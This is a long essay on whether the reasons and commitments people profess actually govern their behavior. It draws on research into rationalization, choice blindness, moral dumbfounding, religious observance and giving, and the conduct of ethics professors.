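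Disgust could also explain these results, since a person can dislike being reminded of a carcass without caring what happened to the animal. A better test would use reminders that aren't disgusting, such as a plain description of how farms treat pigs, and then let people choose privately what to buy. Arguments can have some effect on what people buy, since university students in one classroom study bought somewhat less meat after discussing the ethics of eating it. Researchers could also offer meat-eaters the plain description and let them decline it unobserved. People who only pretend to care about animals would have little reason to decline, because the description wouldn't trouble them.

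## Are the reasons people give the reasons that moved them?

If researchers asked a meat-eater why she had declined to read about how farms treat pigs, she would probably have an answer, and she might believe it. Ruth, the anti-poverty fundraiser, can also explain why she works for a housing charity. Her explanation is the most obvious evidence that her project governs her career, but she may have come up with it after she took the job, which psychologists call post hoc rationalization.

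### Stockings, detergents and a novel

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against trusting the reasons people give for their behavior. In one study, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when an interviewer suggested it.

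In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named an example from each of several categories. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such questions, learning the related pair doubled the share who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These explanations may have been partly right, since 10 percent gave the expected answer without having learned the related pair. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that something else may often have influenced participants more than the factor the researchers varied.

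People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it added to the impact.

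People who only read descriptions of several of these experiments named much the same causes as the participants had. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants were judging which causes seemed plausible, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than remembering what had influenced them. A life project is a very plausible cause of a career, so Ruth may cite hers whether or not it influenced her, just as the students credited the crib.

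### When people explain themselves accurately

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would explain their behavior accurately when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. If Ruth says she took the job partly for the salary, she is probably right. She is less likely to notice that she preferred the charity because she interviewed there last. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misexplain their behavior in ordinary life.

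The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that people can report their thoughts accurately while they are having them, and that errors arise mostly when researchers ask for explanations later. John Adair and Barry Spinner objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that cues about what the researchers expected could explain the new results.

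Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, thinks that the stocking study in particular proves little. The pairs were identical, so shoppers had no good answer when asked which was best, and it was reasonable to make one up. They also didn't know that the researchers were interested in position, so their failure to mention it doesn't show that they couldn't detect its effect. The first objection doesn't apply to a companion study, in which 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also tended to prefer the one on the right.

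*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and that the last pair felt softest, without knowing that the order of the pairs had affected how it felt. This is a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help much with life projects. Whether Ruth's project governs her career depends on what caused her choices, and she could describe her deliberations perfectly without knowing those causes.

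### Split brains

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found striking examples of invented reasons in patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, each half sees only what appears on the opposite side of a screen, and usually only the left half can speak.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a picture of a chicken claw on his right, which the left half of his brain saw, and a snowy scene on his left, which the right half saw. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, hadn't seen the snow, but when they asked about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean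 out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga thought that everyone has a system in the left half of the brain, which he called the interpreter, that produces such explanations. If he was right, people could be confidently wrong about why they act, as Kurzban's comparison with a press secretary also implies. But P.S. lacked information that other people have. As Stafford points out, such cases can't show that people with intact brains often invent their reasons.

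### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for the alternative. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden first demonstrated it in 2005. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

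According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of the swaps when they happened, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices didn't differ significantly in measures such as certainty and detail.

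That similarity doesn't mean that the reasons for real choices were false too. Participants held a photograph while they spoke, and they may have described its good points in both cases. Few people care much which of two strangers looks better, so a person who fails to notice a swapped photograph might still know exactly why she left the church.

The experiments on moral opinions come closer to professed commitments. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral principles and issues in the news, then used a trick with the paper to reverse two of the opinions each person had just stated. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of their two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had originally said.

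A false answer can also change what people think afterward. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite findings that seconds after accepting a swapped-in option, people like it more. The strongest evidence of a lasting change comes from an experiment on political opinions by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018). The researchers secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given, and participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When participants rated the same issues a week later, their opinions had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the false answers, so making up an argument for a view they never stated can help people adopt it. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

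But the effect has limits. Hall's team had earlier reported that this kind of manipulation shifted voting intentions in Sweden, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no such shift in Argentina. Participants there were also less confident in reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong, and some of their opinions were very hard to manipulate. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from pupil responses and behavior that people detect some swaps without saying so. So people seem to have some record of their real choices, even when they defend a choice they didn't make.

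### Lawyers and judges

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt extended the case against stated reasons to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterward, mainly to persuade others. He says that someone asked to justify a judgment behaves like a lawyer building a case, although she thinks of herself as a judge looking for the truth. People can reason their way to a new judgment or change their minds by reflecting in private, but Haidt thinks they rarely do. He thinks other people's arguments influence us more often, because they trigger new intuitions.

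A correlation between people's reasons and their judgments doesn't show which came first. Haidt discusses a finding by Elliot Turiel and colleagues that people who think life begins at conception generally oppose abortion. Turiel's team took the belief to be the basis for the judgment. Haidt replies that people may feel that abortion is wrong and then adopt a belief that supports the feeling.

His best-known evidence is an interview study with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). The interviewers told 31 students about a college-age brother and sister who have sex once, by choice and with two forms of contraception. The siblings keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Only 20 percent of the students said at first that this was OK. An interviewer argued against the others' reasons, for instance by pointing out that nobody had been hurt. By the end, 32 percent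 said it was OK. Others gave up their reasons but kept their judgment, saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. As late as 2018, a doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, noted that this study was the only direct evidence for it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had good reasons, which the interviewers had ruled out. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average was 25. In a second study, they repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. None of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still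 doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out this inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm was done.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, only 14 believed both that the siblings had caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of the 14 had condemned the act, and after interviews only one of them still condemned it without being able to resolve the contradiction. Royzman and colleagues therefore estimate that one person in 53 was dumbfounded. One in 14 is a fairer figure, because the other 39 students couldn't have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said. That is still far below the 68 percent implied by the original interviews, although 14 students are too few for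 a precise estimate.

These results undermine dumbfounding more than they undermine Haidt's wider theory. Students in the third study judged the siblings four weeks before Royzman and colleagues asked them about harm, and they may have expected harm because they already disapproved. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness. To show that a reason influences a judgment, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the judgment changes. In one such experiment on harmless taboo violations, people judged the acts more harshly when researchers made them think about harm that could have happened. Reasons therefore seem to have some influence even on judgments that Haidt attributes to disgust.

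### How an invented reason can guide the next act

People who invent reasons for what they did may still act on those reasons later. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) argues that this is the purpose of rationalization. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than from beliefs and desires. But evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so the resulting acts often make sense. A person can therefore learn something useful by working out which beliefs and desires would have justified an act and then adopting them, even though they didn't cause it.

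Cushman's example is a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood during pregnancy. Most of the forbidden species are toxic, but women avoid them mainly because others do. Suppose a mother explains her own behavior by deciding that the fish must be dangerous. She is wrong about why she avoided them, but she can now work out that she shouldn't feed them to a sick relative. Her invented reason passes the extension test because she uses it in a situation the taboo doesn't cover.

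Cushman compares this process to Bayesian inference, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Suppose a woman who knows little about snakes instinctively jumps back from one. She had thought there was a 20 percent chance that snakes were dangerous, and she assumes she would jump back from a dangerous animal 90 percent of the time and from a harmless one 10 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that snakes are dangerous as (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69 percent. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how she could learn from an act she performed without thinking.

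This only works if the original impulse was good. If Ruth tenses up beside a homeless man and then looks for a reason, she may decide that homeless people are dangerous. She would have turned a reflex she might have ignored into an opinion that affects which tenants she accepts.

The laboratory evidence that people adopt the reasons they invent is real but modest. In an experiment Cushman cites, Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into believing they had unconsciously chosen between two vacation destinations. Participants then liked the "chosen" place more, which their earlier tastes can't explain, because they hadn't really chosen. But Stafford calculates that the average change was only about 1 percent of the rating scale.

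Altay and Mercier (2020) agree with Cushman that rationalization evolved for a purpose, but they think the purpose is to protect people's reputations. They think an invented reason affects later behavior because other people hold us to it. If Ruth has told her friends that she works for the poor, they may ask her about the rent she charges. If she moved to a city where nobody knew her, Cushman's account predicts that her reason would keep its influence, while Altay and Mercier's predicts that it would weaken.

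On either account, a reason that doesn't explain one act can still explain a later one. Suppose Ruth joined the charity because a friend worked there, and a year later began to say that fighting poverty was her life's work. That project doesn't explain why she took the job. But if she then turns down the developer's offer because evicting poor tenants would betray her work, the project does explain the refusal. So evidence that she made up the reason for her first choice doesn't show that her project has no influence on her later ones.

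We can't determine from Ruth's memory when her project began. In a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students whose opinions had changed after they wrote an essay reported that they had held the new opinions a week earlier. Ruth may sincerely remember that poverty brought her to the charity, even if something else did.

Researchers could get better evidence by recording a landlord's reasons before each choice instead of after it. Suppose she told them in January that nobody should profit from a tenant's poverty. If she could easily raise the rent in June but decided against it for that reason, the reason would have governed her choice, wherever it came from. If she raised the rent and explained that higher rents encourage landlords to build more housing, she would probably be making up reasons to fit each choice.

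## Does religious commitment change everyday behavior?

Religions usually set out their rules long before a believer has to follow them. A Muslim knows she should fast during Ramadan, and a Catholic knows she should go to Mass on Sunday. Neither can easily invent the commitment afterward to fit what she did, so researchers can compare what believers profess with how they behave. They have most often asked whether religious people are more helpful.

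### Are religious people more helpful?

Kelly, Kramer and Shariff (2024), in *Religiosity predicts prosociality, especially when measured by self-report*, combined 701 effects from 237 samples and 811,663 people, treating antisocial conduct as the reverse of helping. The overall correlation between being religious and treating others well was .13. It was .15 when people reported their own conduct and .06 when researchers measured it directly. By Rosenthal and Rubin's rule of thumb, guesses about who helps based on who is religious would be right about 57% of the time for self-reports and 53% for direct measures.

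Kelly and colleagues suggest three explanations for the difference. Laboratory tests may miss much of the help that religious people give. Religious people may also overstate how helpful they are. Finally, people who like to look good may overstate both their helpfulness and their religiosity, in which case part of the correlation would have nothing to do with religion.

The first explanation could account for much of the gap between laboratory tests and self-reports. A laboratory test usually records one act, such as giving a few dollars to a stranger, while a questionnaire often asks about months of conduct. Suppose religiosity correlates at .06 with each of ten helpful acts, and the acts correlate with one another at .08. Religiosity would then correlate at about .14 with the total, close to the figure for self-reports, even if no one exaggerated. The strangers in laboratory tests are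 also unlike the people whom believers help most. A literature review in *Helping Across Boundaries* describes a moderate tendency among religious people to favor members of their own group.

There is also evidence for the third explanation. In 2010 Constantine Sedikides and Jochen Gebauer found that people who tend to give flattering answers about themselves also tend to say they are religious, especially in countries where religion is widely respected. Researchers can check for exaggeration more directly by asking about something they can count, such as church attendance.

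### Who was in church on Sunday?

For decades, about 40 percent of Americans told pollsters that they had been to church or synagogue in the past week. In 1993 the sociologists Kirk Hadaway, Penny Long Marler and Mark Chaves compared such answers with attendance counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?* (Hadaway and Marler 1998) reports that about 20 percent of Protestants attended while 40 percent said they did, and 28 percent of Catholics attended while 50 percent said they did. The researchers later counted worshippers at 38 masses in the Ohio county. In an average week, 24 percent of the county's Catholics came, while 51 percent of Catholics in a local poll said they had been.

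Less than 2 percent of those polled counted activities such as weddings, choir practice or, in one man's case, mowing the church lawn as attendance. At a large evangelical church in the South, most people who misreported their attendance said they normally went every week, while people who rarely went gave accurate answers. Hadaway and Marler think committed members take the question to be about what kind of person they are, and that saying no would feel like disowning the church.

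The wording of a survey question affects how many people say they go to church. When Gallup asked people in Britain directly, 21 percent said they had been to church in the past week. When it listed churchgoing among other weekend activities, 14 percent chose it. The true figure was about 10 percent. Speaking to an interviewer also affects the answers. The journalist Cathy Lynn Grossman describes an American study in which 15 percent of Catholics said by phone that they didn't go to church, compared with 33 percent online.

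Exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Researchers Challenge Data on Churchgoing*, the sociologist Robert Woodberry thinks polls include too many churchgoers because they are easier to reach at home and more willing to answer. He put weekly attendance at about 29 percent, higher than Hadaway's estimate but well below 40 percent.

Some people still call themselves churchgoers after they have mostly stopped going. The Archdiocese of San Francisco counted 205,000 people at Mass in 1961 and 107,000 about 35 years later, but the share of local Catholics who said they attended hardly changed between surveys in 1972 and 1996.

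*Religious Worship Attendance in America* (Pope, 2024) measured attendance with smartphone location data rather than self-reports. Devin Pope, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from about 2.1 million American smartphones over 47 weeks in 2019 and early 2020. He counted a visit to a place of worship if it fell on that religion's main day of worship, and he compared the results with a Pew Research Center survey.

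| Attends worship | Say they do | Phone shows they do |
|---|---|---|
| At least once a year | 46% | 73% |
| At least monthly | 30% | 21% |
| Weekly | 22% | 5% |

The phone data show more yearly visitors than the survey partly because they include people attending weddings and funerals, which survey respondents were told to leave out. Pope counted people as weekly attenders if they went in at least 36 of the 47 weeks. When he included visits on any day of the week, the share rose to 9 percent, which he considers too high because it includes parents dropping children off at a church preschool.

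The demographer Lyman Stone objected that people leave their phones at home when they go to church, and that coverage inside church buildings may be poor. In *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance* (2024), Pope answers that 87 percent of regular worshippers in a survey of 5,000 people said they always or almost always take their phones with them. Pope's method predicted baseball attendance almost exactly, but it undercounted crowds at professional basketball games by about 30 percent.

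A 30 percent undercount would distort the weekly figure far more than the other estimates. Someone who went to church in 44 of the 47 weeks, and whose phone registered 70 percent of those visits, would appear to have gone about 31 times, too few to count as a weekly attender. Pope's estimate for a typical week, about 45 million people or 14 percent of the population, would change less. If the phones missed 30 percent of visits, the true share would be 20 percent, close to the 19 percent in a government survey that asks people to list everything they did the day before. So Americans probably exaggerate how regularly they go, but by less than the gap between 22 and 5 percent suggests. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which also issued Pope's paper, lists its version as currently unavailable and gives no reason.

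### A man in a doorway

In December 1970, John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether religious people help when they come across someone in need. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). Some were assigned the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help him. The others were assigned the topic of jobs for seminary graduates. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

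The researchers also varied how hurried the students were. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help, counting those who only told someone else about the man.

| What the assistant said | Students | Offered help |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 63% |
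| Go right over | 22 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 10% |

How religious the students were, and in what way, did not predict whether they helped, although it was related to how they helped. The experiment shows that slight time pressure can stop people committed to helping strangers from doing so, at least in a sample of 40. It can't show whether seminarians help more than other people, because all the students were preparing for religious work. Darley and Batson did not think the hurried students were callous. The students had promised to help the experimenter, who was waiting for them, and some may have been too rushed to realize that the man needed help.

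In the study, 53 percent of the students who were going to speak about the parable offered help, compared with 29 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 points fewer helpers among those speaking about the parable to 54 points more. People often cite the study as evidence that thinking about the parable made no difference, but Anthony Greenwald pointed out in 1975 that the data only weakly support that claim.

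### Do reminders of religion make people behave better?

Psychologists have since tested religious reminders, or primes, in many experiments. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan asked people to unscramble sentences, some of which contained words such as "divine" and "God". Participants then divided $10 with a stranger. Among the 50 participants in the first experiment, those who had seen the religious words gave away $4.22 on average and the others gave $1.84.

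In 2016 Shariff and colleagues pooled 93 experiments on religious priming, which exposes people to religious words or ideas before a task, and found an average effect of g = 0.40. For the 25 that measured helpful or honest conduct, it was 0.27. The primes had no reliable effect on people who weren't religious. Michiel van Elk and colleagues reanalyzed the data with two methods of correcting for publication bias, and an effect remained under only one of them. Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated one priming experiment in a preregistered study of 650 people, and the religious words made no difference to how much people gave. A similar experiment, in which people recalled the Ten Commandments before solving puzzles, also failed to replicate.

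Hidden words may be too weak a reminder of religion. In 2019 Cindel White and colleagues openly asked people to think about God before dividing money, and believers became more generous. Outside the laboratory, religious services and calls to prayer regularly remind believers of their religion, and some studies have found that they behave differently at those times.

Deepak Malhotra asked bidders in online charity auctions to keep bidding. Religious people were more likely than others to respond to an appeal "for charity" on the day they attended worship, but not on other days. Benjamin Edelman found that in American postal areas where more people attend services, a smaller share of subscriptions to online pornography began on Sundays. Total subscriptions were about the same as elsewhere, so churchgoers may have subscribed on other days instead. In Marrakesh, Erik Duhaime offered shopkeepers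 a choice between keeping some money and giving a larger sum to charity. All of them gave the full amount while the call to prayer was audible, compared with about 60 percent at other times.

These studies are small or compare places instead of people, but they fit Van Leeuwen's idea that religious credence guides people mainly in religious settings. Such a commitment can still pass the difference test. Someone who gives generously on Sundays because she has been to church would have given less if she had not gone, even if the effect wears off by Tuesday.

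### Pilgrims and new converts

Comparing religious people with others can't show whether religion changed anyone. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* notes that helpful people may be drawn to religion, or an agreeable personality may make people both helpful and religious. Circumstances also affect religious observance. *Measuring Religion from Behavior* tracked observance in Afghanistan through mobile phone records and found that people became more observant when the climate damaged the economy.

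A lottery gets around this problem. Pakistan's government uses one to allocate visas for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca that Muslims should make at least once if they can. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer surveyed about 1,600 applicants for the 2006 Hajj some months after the pilgrims returned. Winners and losers had all applied, so on average they should have been equally devout beforehand.

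Nearly all the lottery winners went on the pilgrimage, and roughly one in ten losers found another way to go. To estimate the effect of the pilgrimage itself, the researchers divided the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by the difference in the share of each group that went. If winning raised the share who prayed regularly in a mosque by 9 percentage points and the chance of going by 90 points, then the pilgrimage would have raised regular prayer by 9 / 0.9 = 10 points.

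Pilgrims prayed in the mosque more often and were almost twice as likely to fast outside Ramadan. They relied less on local customs such as wearing amulets. They also became more favorable to women's education and work, and more inclined to see other ethnic groups and sects as equals. They did not become more hostile to non-Muslims or gain much formal religious knowledge. Clingingsmith and colleagues think that meeting Muslims from around the world changed them more than religious teaching did.

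This is good evidence that a religious experience can change people who are already committed. But most of the outcomes come from the pilgrims' own answers. People in Pakistan honor a returned pilgrim and expect him to be devout, so he may overstate how often he prays, much as American churchgoers overstate their attendance. A survey also can't show whether someone who now says all sects are equal would hire a member of another sect.

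In the Philippines, Gharad Bryan, James Choi and Dean Karlan ran an experiment with an evangelical charity that taught very poor families. They randomly assigned 320 communities to receive lessons in Christian values and theology, lessons in health and earning a living, both, or neither. This let them measure what the religious lessons added.

Six months after the program ended, people who had been offered the religious lessons were more religious and reported incomes about 9 percent higher than the others. But their total working hours, consumption, food security and life satisfaction were not significantly higher, and they considered themselves poorer relative to their neighbors. They may have earned more and saved the difference, or they may only have reported earning more. After 30 months, they were no longer significantly more religious, though more of them called themselves Protestant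 and fewer called themselves Catholic.

The label lasted longer than the religious intensity, which suggests that a few months of teaching is not enough to give most people a project that governs their behavior. The result doesn't rule out lasting effects from conversion, because the charity chose the communities and invited the families, and a person who seeks out a religion on her own may change more.

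### Rules that other people can check

The correlations with helping are small, but some differences between religious groups are very large. Pew Research Center surveys asked people about conduct that their religions regulate or encourage.

| Conduct | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Is vegetarian (India) | Jains, 92% | Muslims, 8% |
| Keeps kosher at home (United States) | Orthodox Jews, 95% | Reform Jews, 5% |
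| Children per adult aged 40 to 59 (United States) | Orthodox Jews, 3.3 | Other Jews, 1.4 |
| Children per adult aged 40 to 59 (United States) | Latter-day Saints, 3.4 | Atheists, 1.6 |

By Rosenthal and Rubin's rule of thumb, a 92–8 split corresponds to a correlation of .84, far larger than the .06 for measured helping. Giving follows the same pattern. In a 2011 Pew survey, 79 percent of American Latter-day Saints said they paid their church a tithe, a tenth of their income. Christian Smith and colleagues estimated that the typical American Christian gives about half a percent of income.

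Religious people differ much less from others in general virtues. In another Pew survey, highly religious Americans were about as likely as others to say they had recently lost their temper, no less likely to say they had overeaten, and only slightly less likely to say they had told a white lie. But they were much more likely to say they had given money, time or goods to the poor in the past week.

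One reason people follow specific religious rules more reliably than general ideals is that a specific rule leaves less room for excuses. A person who professes kindness can lose her temper and still think of herself as kind, but someone whose religion forbids pork knows she has broken the rule when she eats bacon. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of specificity also predicts this difference. Another reason is that other people can often see whether someone keeps a specific rule. Families share meals, tithes leave records, and neighbors notice who breaks a fast.

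A specific rule isn't enough on its own to change behavior. The Catholic Church forbids artificial contraception, but researchers at the Guttmacher Institute found in 2011 that 98 percent of sexually experienced American Catholic women had used it at some point. Other parishioners can't see whether a couple obeys. The Church also requires Mass every Sunday, yet by Pope's figures only about one in fifty Catholics attends weekly, compared with one in seven Latter-day Saints. Latter-day Saint congregations are small and many members have jobs in them, so others notice when they are absent. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Pope assigned people to the religion whose buildings they visited most. A lapsed Catholic who goes only at Christmas is therefore still counted as Catholic, while a lapsed Latter-day Saint who never goes isn't counted at all.

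Most of these figures are self-reports, but there is independent evidence for fasting. Muslims fast during daylight in Ramadan, which moves through the seasons, so the length of the fast varies with the year and the latitude. Filipe Campante and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that in years when the fast was longer, Muslim countries had slower economic growth but greater reported well-being. Longer Ramadan days had no such effect in other countries. Fasting therefore seems to pass the cost test across whole populations, although some people may fast only because their neighbors do.

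### Is it belief, community or selection?

Members of a strict religion might keep its rules because they believe in them, because others would notice if they didn't, because people who dislike the rules have left, or for a combination of these reasons. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that strict rules drive away half-hearted members, and that those who remain contribute more because everyone around them is committed. A researcher who surveyed such a church would find nearly everyone keeping the rules, even if the rules had changed nobody's behavior.

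Selection could easily distort comparisons like those in Pope's data. About 2 percent of people who never or rarely attended worship visited a strip club during the study period, compared with 0.9 percent of weekly attenders. Weekly attenders also went less often to casinos and liquor stores, which fits what many churches teach. But they went less often to the gym too, which few churches discourage, perhaps because they are older. Pope warns against treating any of these differences as effects of religion.

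Changes in the law give better evidence, because they affect people who have already joined. Many American states once banned most shopping on Sundays. Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that when states repealed these laws, church attendance and donations fell. Drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious, and the gap in heavy drinking between them and other people shrank by about half. Repealing a shopping law doesn't obviously change what anyone believes about God, and it can't change who was already religious. So regular attendance itself seems to have kept some people from drinking.

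Research on church scandals supports the same conclusion. Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied American neighborhoods before and after news of sexual abuse by Catholic clergy. Attendance and charitable giving fell and stayed lower, while people's religious beliefs showed no lasting change. If belief alone had produced the giving, it should have continued. But some people may have stopped giving because they no longer trusted charities connected with the Church, in which case their faith could still have motivated their earlier giving.

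A study in New Zealand also suggests that attending religious services increases donations. Joseph Bulbulia and colleagues followed 33,198 people over several years, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists use cutting-edge analysis to determine whether church attendance really boosts charitable acts*. They estimated that if every adult attended at least four times a month, donations would rise by about NZ$2.4 billion a year, roughly 4 percent of the government's budget. The effect on each person was modest, and simpler methods overstated it. The estimates assume that the researchers accounted for all the important differences between attenders and non-attenders, and they rely on participants' own reports of their giving. Ending religious services wouldn't reliably reduce donations, probably because few New Zealanders attend now.

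The economist Bradley Ruffle and the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared people who share a religion but worship differently by running an experiment in kibbutzim, Israeli communities whose members traditionally share property. Two members of the same kibbutz, who didn't know each other's identity, could each take money from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Otherwise the researchers increased whatever was left by half and divided it between them, so the pair earned the most in total if neither took anything.

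In an experiment where kibbutz members could take money from a shared pool, men in religious kibbutzim took less than women did. These men are expected to pray together three times a day, but the women are not. Men who attended synagogue more often also took less. In secular kibbutzim, men and women took about the same. The religious men and women presumably hold similar beliefs, so belief alone can't easily explain the difference. Praying together may build trust, or more cooperative men may attend more often.

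Religion may also matter less where other institutions regulate behavior. *Religion and Cooperation across the Globe* (Valencia Caicedo, Dohmen and Pondorfer, 2023) uses surveys of about 75,000 people in more than 70 countries. Believers in the major world religions scored higher on trust, altruism and returning favors than people with no religion, even after adjustment for factors such as age, education and income. The relation was weaker in countries with stronger state institutions. If religion worked only by changing what people value, the strength of those institutions shouldn't make much difference.

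Belief still seems necessary for some conduct, such as the financial choices that Harold Camping's followers made before his predicted end of the world. A Muslim who fasts alone in a city where nobody knows her isn't doing so to impress her neighbors. But researchers rarely observe belief and congregation membership separately.

Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes from the nineteenth century, some religious and some founded on secular ideals such as socialism. Both kinds made similar demands, and many communes required members to give up alcohol, meat or private property, for example. The more a religious commune demanded of its members, the longer it tended to last. In the secular communes, the number of demands made no detectable difference.

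## Do philosophical and ideological commitments change conduct?

Ethics professors spend their careers on arguments about how people should live, but they have no congregation to notice whether they follow the conclusions. If argument alone can make a commitment govern behavior, the effect should be visible among them. In the late 2000s, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust began comparing ethicists' behavior with that of other philosophers, and often with that of professors outside philosophy.

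### Ethics professors

Several of Schwitzgebel and Rust's measures did not depend on what professors said about themselves. They looked up professors' voting records in five American states and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Schwitzgebel checked which philosophy books were missing from university libraries. At conferences, he, Rust and others noted how often people talked during lectures, let doors slam or left cups behind. In 2009 Schwitzgebel and Rust also surveyed 573 professors about their moral opinions and conduct.

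| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Say they ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Say their driver's license marks them as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
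| Answered emails that seemed to come from students | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes cast per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combines 17 measures of conduct. On average, ethicists fell short of the expected conduct 30.1 percent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 percent. Pooling the roughly 18,000 observations gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, from 1.5 percentage points fewer lapses among ethicists to 0.8 points more. This rules out a large difference in the kinds of conduct measured most, courtesy at conferences and answering email. Ethicists could still behave better in ways nobody measured, such as being gentler with their children.

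The professors' descriptions of themselves were not very reliable. In a draft of the survey paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust report that 122 professors claimed to answer every student email and received all three test messages. Only 31 percent of them answered all three, although some professors said later that they had been thinking only of students whose names they knew.

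Ethicists who condemned eating meat avoided it about as often as other professors who condemned it, although the overall figures make it look as if ethicists ignore their own conclusions. Among ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27 percent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of those who did not call it bad. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 percent. Overall, 60 percent of ethicists condemned eating meat and 37 percent had eaten it. If 60 percent of the professors outside philosophy had condemned it too, we would expect about 34 percent of them to have eaten it (0.6 × 23 + 0.4 × 51).

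Other philosophers condemned eating meat less often than ethicists did but ate no more of it, and this comparison is harder to explain away. In all three groups, about a quarter of the people who called eating meat bad had eaten it at their last evening meal. The survey can't show whether condemning meat led professors to give it up or whether those who already ate little found it easy to condemn.

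Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey, with a preregistered plan, among 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other professors on most issues, and on some issues they held more lenient opinions. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists condemned eating meat more and said they ate less. But the American and European samples differed from each other far more than ethicists differed from their colleagues in either place. The surveys were about a decade apart, so customs may have changed between them.

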